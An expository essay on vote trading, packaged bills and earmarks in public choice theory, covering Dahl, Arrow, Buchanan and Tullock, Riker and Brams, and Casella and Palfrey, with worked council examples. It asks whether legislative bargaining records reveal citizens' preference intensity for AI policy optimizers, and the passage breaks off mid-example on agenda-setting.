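# Political Bargaining and AI Policy Advice: Do Logrolling and Earmarks Show What Citizens Want?

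## What majority votes leave out, and the question for AI advisers

Lawmakers bargain over legislation by trading votes, joining unrelated proposals into one bill, and securing public money for projects at home. Scholars of public choice, the field that applies economic reasoning to politics, have argued since the 1960s about what these bargains reveal. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who defended vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), thought it let people give weight to the things they care about most. Their critics see power, agenda control and waste in the same bargains. The dispute now also matters for AI systems that advise on policy, which need some estimate of what citizens want. Their builders have to decide whether legislative deals count as evidence.

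A majority vote records which side each person is on, but not preference intensity, which is how much each person gains or loses from the decision. Suppose a town of 100 voters must decide whether to close a bus line and return the savings to residents. Sixty voters never ride the bus and would each gain $10 a year. Forty depend on it and would each lose $100. The town votes 60 to 40 to close the line. The winners gain $600 in total and the losers lose $4,000, leaving the town $3,400 worse off. In a second town, the forty riders have another bus nearby and would lose only $5 each. That town also votes 60 to 40 to close the line, but ends up $400 better off.

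Real electorates sometimes resemble the first town. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2020) report asking Californians in May 2016 how they would vote on four propositions proposed for that November's ballot. Each person also divided 100 points among the four by importance. One proposition would have required police to check immigration status after an infraction and to report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities. In a sample of 306 people, 125 favored it, 129 opposed it and the rest abstained. It would have lost a majority vote in that sample even though its supporters cared more, giving it 4,340 points (about 35 each) to the opponents' 3,468 (about 27 each).

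The finding is fragile, though. In a second sample of 313 people, the same proposition lost by 136 to 130, and the opponents also had more points, 4,269 to 4,137. On the other three propositions, the majority had more points in both samples. So there was one mismatch in eight contests, which chance differences between the samples could explain. A majority has an advantage in total intensity because it has more people, so a minority can exceed it only when the vote is close or the minority feels much more strongly.

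### Dahl's intensity problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl named the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He observed that a person may accept majority rule when both sides feel about equally strongly, but find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Casella and Sanchez read Dahl as saying that the minority should be able to prevail in such a case, if it really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. He saw no realistic way to arrange this, because intensities are hard to observe, someone has to decide which cases qualify, and the American constitution has other aims. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, lists judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate among the remedies he rejected. The Senate gives extra weight to residents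 of small states, whether or not they feel more strongly about the issue.

Some theorists doubt that intensity should count at all. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote Henry Mayo, who held that if the question is put in such artificial terms, a lukewarm 50 percent plus one should overrule a passionate 50 percent minus one. Their own example is a dinner party where three of the four people don't much mind how they spend the evening, while the fourth is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Giving way to him looks both fair and prudent, but Kendall and Carey refuse to turn this into a principle that intense preferences win because they are intense. They have a point, since a zealot may care enormously about how his neighbors pray, and the strength of his feelings does not settle how much weight they should get.

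Equal votes also have a principled defense. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The rule must handle every possible pattern of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively when voters change sides. The theorem is sound, but it represents each vote only as +1 or −1, so it doesn't settle whether ballots should also record how strongly voters feel.

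### Arrow and the missing common unit

Kenneth Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people hold their preferences. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he asked how a society could derive a collective ranking of policies from its members' rankings alone. He proved that, with three or more options, no procedure can do this for every possible set of rankings while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator, and making the collective choice between any two options depend only on how people rank those two. One response, which the economist Amartya Sen championed, is that rankings contain too little information for this purpose.

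Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because, he wrote, it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). He objected that no fact determines how strong one person's preference must be to offset another person's opposite preference. He could still grant that people have stronger and weaker preferences, and even that someone might measure them.

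Measuring each person separately, however accurately, does not meet this objection. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds even if every voter's gains and losses are measured perfectly, each on a scale private to that voter. The bus line shows why adding up these measurements doesn't help. If nothing ties the scales together, multiplying one person's readings by a positive number only changes the units, like going from inches to centimeters. Dividing the forty riders' losses by ten therefore changes no fact about anyone, yet it changes the total for closing the line from −3,400 to 600 − 400 = +200, turning a net loss into a net gain.

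Total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses, is meaningful only if each person's welfare is measured in the same unit. If W<sub>i</sub>(x) is person i's welfare under policy x, this means that the only permitted rescaling replaces W<sub>i</sub> with aW<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>, where a is positive and the same for everyone. The constants b<sub>i</sub> may differ from person to person because they cancel when one subtracts welfare under one policy from welfare under another. Rescaling therefore changes the bus line's −3,400 to −3,400a, which is still negative because a is positive.

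Dollars were a poor common unit in the two towns because $100 is a nuisance to one rider and a week's food to another. The California survey instead gave everyone 100 points, so someone whose livelihood depended on one proposition had no more points to use than someone bored by all four. Another method puts each person's best outcome at the top of a shared scale and their worst at the bottom. It counts a modest eater with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, which may be unfair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Comparing people's resources avoids some of the moral problems, but it doesn't measure how much they care.

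Scholars disagree about how serious these problems are. Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"*, called Dahl's perplexity about the basis of intensity judgments "peculiar". Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparisons between people are legitimate even in the theory of voting, where Arrow's exclusion of them is most appealing. Despite his doubts, Dahl held that we "must guess intelligently about such things".

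How accurate the guess must be depends on the case. Closing the bus line in the first town would come out ahead only if a dollar mattered less than 15 percent as much to a rider as to a non-rider, and few people would believe that of riders who depend on the bus. In the first California sample, the result would reverse if an opponent's point stood for just over 25 percent more welfare than a supporter's, and nobody could rule that out. Rough comparisons can settle lopsided cases but not close ones, even with better arithmetic.

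### Deals as evidence

Dahl offered no rule for weighing intensity, but he described American government as "minorities rule". Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that the phrase refers to organized minorities bargaining constantly while most citizens pay little attention. If people organize over what matters most to them, their bargains may reflect some of the intensity that votes leave out. Dahl's critics read his account as a defense of rule by elites. Both views could be partly right, since a group may be influential because its members care or because they have money and a good lobbyist.

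The bargains take a few standard forms. In logrolling, or vote trading, a lawmaker supports another's proposal in return for support on her own. For example, a member from a farming district votes to dredge a harbor, and the member from the port votes for crop insurance. A package joins several proposals in one bill, so that all pass or all fail. If party leaders put the dredging and the crop insurance in one bill, they arrange the same exchange without anyone having to promise a vote, which is why Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, class packages as implicit trades. An earmark is money in a spending bill directed to a named local project at a lawmaker's request, such as $2 million to repair a bridge in her district. These deals leave traces in roll-call votes, amendments, packages and earmarks, which together make up the bargaining record.

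An AI policy optimizer scores policies against an estimate of what people want and recommends the highest-scoring one. A city might give it ten transport plans and ask which one residents would like most. Its answer can be no better than the estimate. An optimizer that knew only how residents had voted would recommend closing the bus line in both of the towns above, and in the first town it would be wrong by $3,400 a year. Its builders therefore have a reason to look for evidence of how strongly people feel, and legislatures already produce a large record of bargaining.

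Whether that record is worth using depends on what it adds. Here it counts as signal if it improves an estimate of citizens' intensities beyond what their votes and polls already show. In symbols, let θ be the true intensities, V the votes and polls, and B the bargaining record. B is signal if

E[(θ − estimate from V and B)²] < E[(θ − estimate from V alone)²],

that is, if the expected squared error falls once B is added. Whatever varies in the record for reasons unrelated to intensity is noise. Much of it comes from bargaining power, the ability to move an outcome for reasons other than intensity, such as a committee seat or control of the agenda. A district may get its bridge because its member chairs the right committee. An ideal statistician would discount the bridge accordingly and lose nothing by having seen it. An optimizer that took the bridge as proof of need could end up with a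 worse estimate than if it had never processed the spending bill.

The definition becomes harder to satisfy as polls improve. Kendall and Carey doubted in 1968 that asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" measures intensity in any politically useful sense. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested a similar idea by randomly assigning American respondents to different question formats. Agree-or-disagree items were better at identifying people who care enough to act on their opinions when followed by a question about personal importance. Lawmakers' deals may well add something to a plain poll, but they can add less to one that already asks people what matters to them.

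### Information and welfare

A deal can be good evidence of how strongly people care and still do harm. For example, suppose a council with one member each from the districts North, South and East votes on a library for North and a swimming pool for South. The numbers are each district's gains and losses in a common unit, and each member votes as her district wishes.

| District | Library | Pool | Both |
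|---|---|---|---|
| North | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| South | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| East | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Without a trade, each project fails by two votes to one. North and South then agree to vote for each other's projects, both projects pass, and the two districts gain 4 each. An observer learns from the trade that North gains more from the library than it loses from the pool, and that South gains more from the pool than it loses from the library. Total welfare nevertheless falls by 2, because East loses 10. East's loss is an externality, meaning a gain or loss that falls on people who took no part in the trade.

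If East lost 1 on each project instead of 5, the first votes and the trade would be the same, and the observer would learn exactly what she learned before, but the deal would raise total welfare by 6. Whether the deal served people depends on the size of East's losses, which the deal did not reveal. Projects may also be worth building when the bill shows an analyst nothing about who cares most, as when party leaders fill it by formula, with one project for every district.

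The trade shows that North gains more from the library than it loses from the pool, but not how much more, because a gain of 2 would have produced the same bargain as a gain of 5. It also compares only North's own gains and losses, so it doesn't provide the common unit that Arrow found missing. And the chance to trade depends on more than how strongly a member feels. Casella and Macé point out that when two voters both gain from a swap, each must have given up a pivotal vote, one whose change would change the outcome. A member whose votes are not pivotal may therefore have nothing to trade, even if they care more than anyone else in the chamber.

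## How trading votes can show what people care about most

Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, notes that voters have an incentive to call every issue vital, which makes their word hard to rely on. But a person who trades votes has to give up her say on one issue to gain influence over another. Gordon Tullock put such trading at the center of his 1959 article *Problems of Majority Voting*, and he and James Buchanan reprinted parts of it in *Simple Majority Voting*, Chapter 10 of *The Calculus of Consent*. Charles Rowley, in his introduction to Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004), recalls that most economists and almost all political scientists of the time firmly supported majority voting.

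Buchanan and Tullock begin with the referendum, where a voter has almost no chance to trade votes. He doesn't know when another issue will come up, his vote is a tiny share of the total, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whether he kept his word. They thought it obvious that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter could both end up better off, in their own judgment, if the opponent could offer the supporter something in exchange for his vote. They imagined a national proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might win a referendum because many voters mildly favored it. In Congress it would fail, because the threatened members would promise support on other bills to colleagues who voted against it.

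This argument is about outcomes, but it also suggests that trades can be used as evidence. Buchanan and Tullock expected each voter to keep trading until what they would give up in the next trade was worth as much to them as what they would get. If members do give way on issues they care little about and insist on those they care a lot about, someone who can see the trades should be able to infer their priorities.

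### The farmers' roads

In the chapter's main example, 100 farmers live in a township crossed by state highways. They can reach the highways only by local roads, each of which serves four or five farmers. Any farmer may propose repairing a road, a simple majority decides, and all 100 share the cost through the property tax. If the farmers vote on each road separately and only in their own interest, every proposal fails, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they don't use. They can get their roads repaired by trading votes, with the farmers on one road voting to repair other roads in return for votes for their own.

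Buchanan and Tullock then showed that the farmers would spend too much. For example (the figures are not theirs), suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers on each, and a repair costs $1,000, or $10 for each of the 100 farmers. The farmers on eleven roads make up a majority of 55. If they agree to repair all eleven, every farmer pays $110, so the deal attracts any farmer in the majority who values her own road's repair at more than that. But a repair is worth its cost only if the road's five farmers value it at at least $200 each. If they value it at $150 each, the township spends $1,000 per road to produce $750 of benefit, and the farmers on the other nine roads pay $110 each and get no repairs.

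Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a majority of 51 farmers is unstable, because the other 49 can win over two of its members by promising them excellent roads. They expected overlapping bargains instead, in which the farmers on each road form a majority with a partly different set of partners. With the figures above, the township then repairs all 20 roads, and every farmer pays $200 for a repair worth $150 to her. Each farmer still has reason to trade, because if she refused, she would go on paying for other people's roads while her own fell apart.

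For comparison, they described farmers who vote on every road by the standard they would want for their own, which they called Kantian voting. The median farmer's standard then prevails, and spending is lower than with vote trading. But they didn't conclude that trading is always worse, because Kantian voting also ignores how strongly people feel. If a minority cares a great deal about good roads all over the township and the rest barely mind the tax, the extra spending may be worth it. Good roads and high taxes alone therefore don't show whether the township is spending too much.

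Buchanan and Tullock also considered replacing the bargains with a formula or an expert's decisions. They thought this could work for a single kind of decision, such as road repair. But they found it "inconceivable" that a formula could weigh irrigation in the West against aid to Israel and the dredging of Baltimore's harbor. An AI policy optimizer is an attempt to build such a formula.

### What an observer can infer from a trade

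A smaller case makes the inference exact. Take the council of three districts again, and call its members North, South and East. North wants the library, South wants the pool, and East now wants a clinic. Each member gains H from her or his own project and loses L = 2 from each of the others, in a common unit. With H = 5 the figures are:

| Member | Library | Pool | Clinic | Library and pool | All three |
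|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +5 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| South | −2 | +5 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| East | −2 | −2 | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Each project fails by two votes to one when the council votes on it alone, but passing all three would leave every member 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 better off. Vote trading is most attractive in cases like this, where every member gains from it.

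North and South don't need East, however. If they swap votes so that the library and the pool pass, each gains H − L, and they will do it whenever H exceeds L. East loses 2L. The change in total welfare is

2(H − L) − 2L = 2(H − 2L),

which is positive only if H exceeds 2L. With H = 5 the swap adds 2. With H = 3, North and South still gain 1 each and still trade, but East loses 4, and the three districts together end up 2 worse off. Whenever H lies between 2 and 4, the two members trade and total welfare falls.

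Larger councils have the same problem. Suppose N members each have a project, with N odd, and a bare majority passes the projects of its own members. Each of them has to accept (N − 1)/2 projects besides her own, so she joins if H exceeds (N − 1)L/2. But each project imposes a loss on all N − 1 other members, so it raises total welfare only if H exceeds (N − 1)L. The welfare threshold is therefore twice the trading threshold, whatever the council's size. In a council of nine with L = 2, members trade once H passes 8, although their projects lower total welfare until H passes 16. The farmers' thresholds of $110 and $200 have nearly the same ratio because, there too, a majority can ignore almost half the people who pay.

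As in the earlier swap, an observer learns only how North and South each rank their own priorities. H is above 2, but it could be 2.1 or 200. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, reach the same conclusion in a general model with any number of proposals. They attach numbers to preferences for convenience, but their results depend only on how each voter ranks the possible outcomes.

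Buchanan and Tullock went further, writing that a majority that feels at least as strongly as the minority on an issue must prevail with or without trading. That is too strong if feelings are measured in a common unit. Suppose North would gain 1 from the library and lose 0.5 from the pool, while South would lose 10 from the library and gain 20 from the pool. Both gain by trading votes, so the library passes even though South minds it ten times as much as North wants it. East could break up the deal by offering to vote for the pool if South opposes the library. Buchanan and Tullock allowed for such counteroffers, but nothing guarantees that East will make one.

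An observer can learn more from the terms of a deal than from the fact that it happened. If North supports both the pool and the clinic to get her library, she must value the library more than she dislikes the other two combined. If all three members join a package because each prefers it to having no projects, total welfare rises, and we can know this without comparing one member's gains with another's. Buchanan and Tullock recognized this too, and traced the whole problem to the rule that makes minorities accept majority decisions without compensation. But a unanimous vote doesn't always mean that everyone gains. With H = 3, East would lose 1 if all three projects went ahead, but 4 under a deal that left her out. If she expected the others to go ahead without her, she would vote for a package that harmed her.

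### Who has a vote to sell

A member's trades reveal her priorities only if she has a pivotal vote to give, meaning one that can change the outcome. Riker and Brams (1973) established this in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* for any swap in which both sides strictly gain. The article is best known for showing how trades that benefit each pair of traders can leave everyone worse off.

Suppose South gives North his vote on the library. This matters only if they disagree about the library, since otherwise North would cast the vote as South would have. If they disagree and the vote changes the result, North gains and South loses. South will therefore make the trade only if the vote he gets in return changes some other result in South's favor.

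A vote on the losing side is never pivotal, because the other side wins with or without it. Each trader must therefore start out winning a close contest she cares less about and losing one she cares more about. Before North and South swapped votes, the pool was losing by one vote with North against it, and the library was losing by one vote with South against it. Casella and Palfrey allow larger trades, in which several votes may be decisive only together, but these trades must also change results for anyone to gain.

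A member who loses on every issue has nothing to sell. East is in that position once North and South have swapped votes. The library and the pool both pass against her wishes, and the clinic fails. She can offer North her vote on the library, but North already has the two votes she needs. East could be losing 4 or 400, and the record would show the same three defeats. A lasting minority may be in this position year after year, and an analyst who took its lack of deals for a lack of feeling could be badly wrong. (Storable votes, which let people save votes from one issue to use on another, would at least spare East the need for a partner.)

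The number of colleagues a member has to win over also depends on the margin. If a council of nine rejects a project by eight votes to one, its supporter needs four more votes. A member whose project fails by five to four needs only one more, even if that member cares no more about the outcome.

All of this assumes that members know how everyone else will vote. Jones instead studies voters who know only how preferences are distributed in general. When every pattern of preferences is as common as its opposite, there is an equilibrium in which voters give up their vote on the issue that matters less to them. With other distributions, a voter can also gain by giving up her vote on the issue that matters more. In one of Jones's examples, 70 percent of voters oppose the first of two issues, while the second splits them evenly. A voter who favors both, and values the first at 0.8 and the second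 at 0.4, can expect to gain by trading away her vote on either one. Her vote on the first issue is unlikely to matter. In a committee of eleven, the other ten split evenly about 10 percent of the time on the first issue and about 25 percent of the time on the second. An observer who saw her trade away her vote on the first issue would wrongly conclude that she cared more about the second.

Uncertainty also makes bluffing possible. A member who secretly likes the pool can pretend to oppose it and demand something from South in return for her support. Her vote then looks like a concession to an observer, even though she gave up nothing. Jones mentions that members have an incentive to misstate their preferences to look like better trading partners.

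The laboratory evidence is more encouraging. Casella and Macé describe an experiment by Casella and Palfrey that gave participants values for several proposals and let them trade votes. On every proposal, participants on average acquired or gave away votes as the theory predicted for their roles. Yet many trades involved votes that were not pivotal and changed nobody's payoff. Participants collected votes on the proposals they valued most even when the extra votes made no difference, perhaps as a precaution against later trades. Their trades therefore followed their priorities, even where they had no reason to trade under the strict theory. But the participants had known payoffs and did not have to answer to party leaders, donors or voters.

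### Trades that nobody writes down

Lawmakers cannot transfer their votes to each other, so they have to trade promises. North votes for the pool on Monday and hopes that South will vote for the library on Thursday. By then South has his pool and could avoid a loss by voting no. Carrubba and Volden (2000), in *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions*, model how such promises can hold without a contract. In their model, as Casella and Macé describe it, members repeatedly vote on one another's projects, and anyone who breaks a promise can expect the others to vote down her future projects.

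A simplified version with two members shows what this takes. Keeping the bargain brings each of them H − L in every round. A member who gets his own project and then votes against his partner's receives H once and nothing afterwards. If he counts a gain in the next round as δ times the same gain now, keeping his word pays when

(H − L)/(1 − δ) ≥ H, which simplifies to δ ≥ L/H.

With L = 2, δ must be at least 0.67 if H = 3, but only 0.4 if H = 5. Bargains hold more easily when members care much more about their own projects than about each other's, which should make it easier to infer intensity from those bargains. But δ itself doesn't depend on intensity. A member who expects to lose his seat has little to fear from retaliation next year, so colleagues may refuse to deal with him even if his district badly needs the pool.

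A district's place in the bargain also depends on more than how much its people care. Carrubba and Volden find that coalitions will be "minimally necessary", just large enough to sustain cooperation, so a member whose vote isn't needed may be left out. The order of votes also matters. In experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy that Casella and Macé review, people who voted on a series of projects approved the early ones more often than the late ones because cooperation was only partial. An analyst who ignored the order would mistake the advantage of an early vote for strong support.

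Some votes look like part of a trade but aren't. *Generous legislators?* (Hortala-Vallve, 2011) considers three lawmakers who deal with each other repeatedly over two bills. In the council example, only North wants the library, only South wants the pool, and East dislikes both but dislikes the pool more. In one equilibrium, East votes for the library, without getting a vote in return, to prevent a deal between North and South that would pass both projects. Her vote therefore doesn't show that her district wants the library or that North did her a favor.

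### Does trading find the majority's will?

Tullock made a bolder claim in an appendix to *The Calculus of Consent* that he wrote alone. Earlier theorists had looked for a voting system that would lead to "the genuine will of a majority", and he thought logrolling solved their problem. Casella and Macé restate his claim as follows: vote trading will reach the Condorcet winner if there is one. A Condorcet winner is an outcome that beats every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote, and an outcome here is a full list of which proposals pass and which fail.

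R. E. Park showed in 1967 that trading votes cannot help members reach a Condorcet winner, an outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if their preferences are separable. Preferences are separable when the value a person puts on one proposal does not depend on which others pass. (A bridge and the only road to it would break this condition, since each is worth little without the other.) If an outcome goes against the majority on some proposal, separability means that the same majority would prefer the outcome with only that decision reversed. The original outcome would lose a head-to-head vote against the new one, so it cannot be the Condorcet winner. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the outcome in which the majority gets its way on every proposal, and members reach that outcome by simply voting on each proposal without trading.

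Trading can therefore leave a Condorcet winner in place, or move away from it and return, but it can never reach one that was not already the outcome before trading. Park's argument also does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists. In the three-member council with L = 2, building nothing is the Condorcet winner when H is below 2, and in that case no two members want to trade. When H is above 2, there is no Condorcet winner. With H = 3, for instance, the majority preferences form a cycle: North and South prefer the library and pool together to nothing, North and East prefer the library alone to the library and pool, and South and East prefer nothing to the library alone.

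Tullock thought trading would also resolve such circles, writing that with logrolling "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". Casella and Palfrey's results partly support him. If trades are binding, some sequence of them always leads to a distribution of votes from which nobody wants to trade further. This happens after the swap between North and South, but a majority, North and East, still prefers the library alone. They can't get it because South now holds two of the three votes on the pool. Casella and Palfrey also show that when a Condorcet winner does exist, trading may lead to a different outcome, except in special cases such as three voters or two proposals.

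Park went further and argued that if trading ever settles down, the result must be the same as if nobody had traded. He was answering the sociologist James Coleman, who had defended vote trading. Riker and Brams note that Coleman called Park's assumptions unrealistically restrictive. Coleman had reason to object, because this part of the argument depends on when members trade and whether their promises bind them, and Casella and Macé point out that Park specified neither. Park's result about the Condorcet winner doesn't depend on these details, because it follows from what the members want.

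That result refutes the idea that trading finds the majority's will, but it weakens the argument from intensity much less. Head-to-head majority votes don't measure how strongly people care, which was Buchanan and Tullock's original complaint. Trading can let an intense minority win only by overturning some decisions that majorities would have made issue by issue. For example, with H = 5, those majorities reject three projects that would together make every member better off.

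## How vote trades and packaged bills can leave people worse off

When North and South swapped votes, East could lose more than the two of them gained. Riker and Brams described a paradox in which every member of a committee makes trades like this, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had traded. Their example has three voters and six proposals, each of which passes if it gets two votes. The table, which Casella and Macé reproduce, shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

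| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Voter 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +6 |

Without trading, all six proposals pass by two votes to one, and each voter gains 2 overall. But voter 2 loses 4 from Y and gains only 2 from X, while voter 3 loses 4 from X and gains only 2 from Y. Voter 2 therefore gives voter 3 her vote on X in exchange for his vote on Y, and they use these votes to defeat both proposals. Each of them gives up 2 and avoids a loss of 4. The other two pairs then make similar trades.

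| After this trade | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Voters 2 and 3 defeat X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 defeat W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 defeat T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade makes both traders better off by 2 and the remaining voter worse off by 6, because that voter wanted both of the defeated proposals and valued each at 3. This loss is the externality of the trade. Each voter takes part in two trades, gaining 4, and sits out one, losing 6. Voter 1 could not have avoided a loss by refusing to trade. After the first trade he is at −4, and his own trade with voter 2 brings him up to −2.

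As with the library and the pool, each trade shows which proposal matters more to each trader, but it doesn't show how much the person left out of the trade loses.

Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society and that systematic trading caused the trouble. They wanted to explain failures like the tariff policy E. E. Schattschneider described in a 1935 book, which lost its point because Congress protected industries so indiscriminately. But their example gives occasional trading little support. Each proposal was worth 1 to the committee as a whole, so the first trade alone lowers the total from 6 to 4. A single trade can help in other committees, but only if the people left out have less at stake.

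### Can the losing voter make a better offer?

Tullock had already answered this kind of objection in *The Calculus of Consent*, where he and Buchanan expected people left out of a bargain to bid for a place in a new one. Suppose voters 2 and 3 plan to go further than in the table and defeat everything except Z and T. They would get 5 each, and voter 1 would get −8. Before they commit, voter 1 could propose passing X, T and V with voter 2 instead. Voter 2 would then get 8 and voter 1 would get 1.

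That rescues voter 1 but leaves voter 3 with −6 and a strong reason to make his own offer. The bidding has no natural end because this committee has no Condorcet winner. The committee cannot protect the original outcome, in which everyone gets 2, because any two voters can get 5 each at the expense of the third. Riker and Brams report that even Coleman later concluded that vote trading was profitable only under "absolutely free and frictionless political exchange".

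### When trading stops

Each trade changes who holds which votes, which may make further trades possible. Riker and Brams suspected that trading could go on forever unless the committee limited it to pairs. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that trading can always reach a stopping point, whatever the number of voters and proposals. Their rules allow groups of any size to exchange any number of votes on any number of proposals, and members may give votes away. The only requirement is that everyone in the group would be strictly better off if the committee voted immediately after the trade. They assume that trades are binding, as if members handed over paper ballots, and that preferences are separable.

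An allocation of votes is stable if no group can make another trade of this kind. Some sequences of trades may cycle forever without reaching a stable allocation. But if every available trade has some chance of happening, trading will eventually stop with probability 1. If members trade only in pairs and exchange no more votes than they need to change the result, every sequence stops.

The proof gives each voter a score. If v<sub>ik</sub> is the number of votes that voter i holds on proposal k, and |z<sub>ik</sub>| is how much she cares about it in either direction, her score is

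Σ<sub>k</sub> |z<sub>ik</sub>| v<sub>ik</sub>.

In Riker and Brams's example, each voter starts with a score of 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 18. Each trade raises both traders' scores by 2, because each gives up a vote on something worth 2 and gets a vote on something worth 4. There are only three votes on each proposal, so no score can exceed 54, and trading has to stop. The general proof is harder because scores can fall when larger groups trade or when traders include spare votes. A higher score doesn't mean a better result. The final result is worth 2 less to each voter than the result at the start, even though all three scores have risen to 22.

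Casella and Palfrey also prove that a stable outcome is Pareto optimal if the whole committee can trade as one group. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If all members preferred another outcome, they could trade votes to reach it. In Riker and Brams's committee, the three voters could agree to reverse all their trades and return to 2 each, so their final position is stable only if nobody can organize a trade among all three.

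However, Pareto optimality is a weak standard. Suppose that voters 2 and 3 defeat X and Y and then trade with each other again to defeat W and V. Each now has the 5 they planned on earlier, and voter 1 has −8. Casella and Macé note that this position is stable even when all three can trade together. Voter 1 can no longer offer to pass X and V, because voter 3 holds two of the three votes on each. The outcome is Pareto optimal, since any change would hurt voter 2 or voter 3, but the total has fallen from 6 to 2 and voter 1 is worse off by 10.

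### Missing the Condorcet winner

Trading can also stop at an outcome that most members like less than the one they started with. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three proposals.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −7 | +1 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −4 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −3 | +4 | +2 | −2 | +2 | +3 |
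| All three | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +5 | +5 |

Without trading, all three proposals pass by three votes to two, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. Voters 2 and 3 then trade votes on A and B, and both proposals fail. Next, voters 4 and 5 trade votes on A and B, and both proposals pass again. Finally, voter 1 gives voter 3 a vote on B in return for a vote on C, so B and C fail and only A passes.

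Voters 1 and 3 each gain 2 from the last trade, but the other three voters would prefer to pass all the proposals. This majority can't restore B, because voter 3 now holds three of the five votes on it and cares more about defeating it than about A and C together. Total welfare has fallen from 5 to 1. This couldn't happen with only three voters, because any two of them form a majority, and a majority never gains by leaving the Condorcet winner.

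The example also counts against the argument in Koehler (1975), *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, that vote trading requires the same preferences as a cyclical majority. That argument implies that a committee with a Condorcet winner has no reason to trade. These five voters have a Condorcet winner and still have a reason to trade, at least when trades are binding and nobody looks ahead.

More foresight doesn't solve the problem. Casella and Macé describe a version of the theory in which members trade only if they prefer the final outcome of the whole sequence of trades to the position they are trading from. Some committees then can't reach any stable outcome by trading. If a Condorcet winner exists and members trade, they can't end up back at it, because nobody would start a sequence that led back to where it began.

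### Trading in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey ran their vote-trading experiment in November 2014 with 85 Columbia University students in committees of five. Each student had one vote on each of two or three proposals and could see everyone's payoffs and votes. A student could offer a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another. When someone accepted, the student who made the offer saw how the trade would change the outcome and then confirmed or rejected it. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten extra seconds after each trade, and the computer then cast everyone's votes.

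The final allocation was stable in 76 percent of rounds with two proposals, and in 64 percent in each of the two versions with three. In every version, more than 80 percent of rounds ended at most one trade away from stability. Part of this success took little effort, because aimless trading can also produce stability. Once a side leads by more than one vote, a swap of single votes can't change the result. Still, the students finished closer to stability than simulated traders who swapped votes at random.

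The trades themselves fit the theory less well. The students made 501 trades, and in each version more than 40 percent of the trades changed neither trader's payoff. Only 17 to 26 percent immediately made both traders better off, compared with 1 to 3 percent of random trades. By the end of the round, trades were about twice as likely to have left the traders worse off as better off.

Students collected spare votes on proposals they were already winning, which widened the margins and made it harder for later trades to change the results. In every version, the most common outcome was the one the committee would have reached without trading, which was also the Condorcet winner and had the highest total payoff. The ineffective trades probably prevented some harmful ones.

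McKelvey and Ordeshook ran an experiment in 1980 and concluded that harmful trading of the kind Riker and Brams described does occur in the laboratory, according to *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012).

### Who assembles the package

Members can lose in the same way without trading if someone else decides what goes into each bill. Casella and Macé describe an example that Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia published in 2017. Its numbers match the council of North, South and East when H = 3, so each member gains 3 from their own project and loses 2 from each of the others. Suppose the council has a chair who doesn't vote, knows what every member wants, and wants all three projects built.

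The projects all fail if the council votes on them separately. They would also fail in a single bill, because each member would lose 1. A bill with only the library and the pool would pass, but it would leave out the clinic. The chair therefore splits each project's funding in half and writes three bills.

| Bill | North | South | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the library, half the pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
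| Half the library, half the clinic | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Half the pool, half the clinic | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

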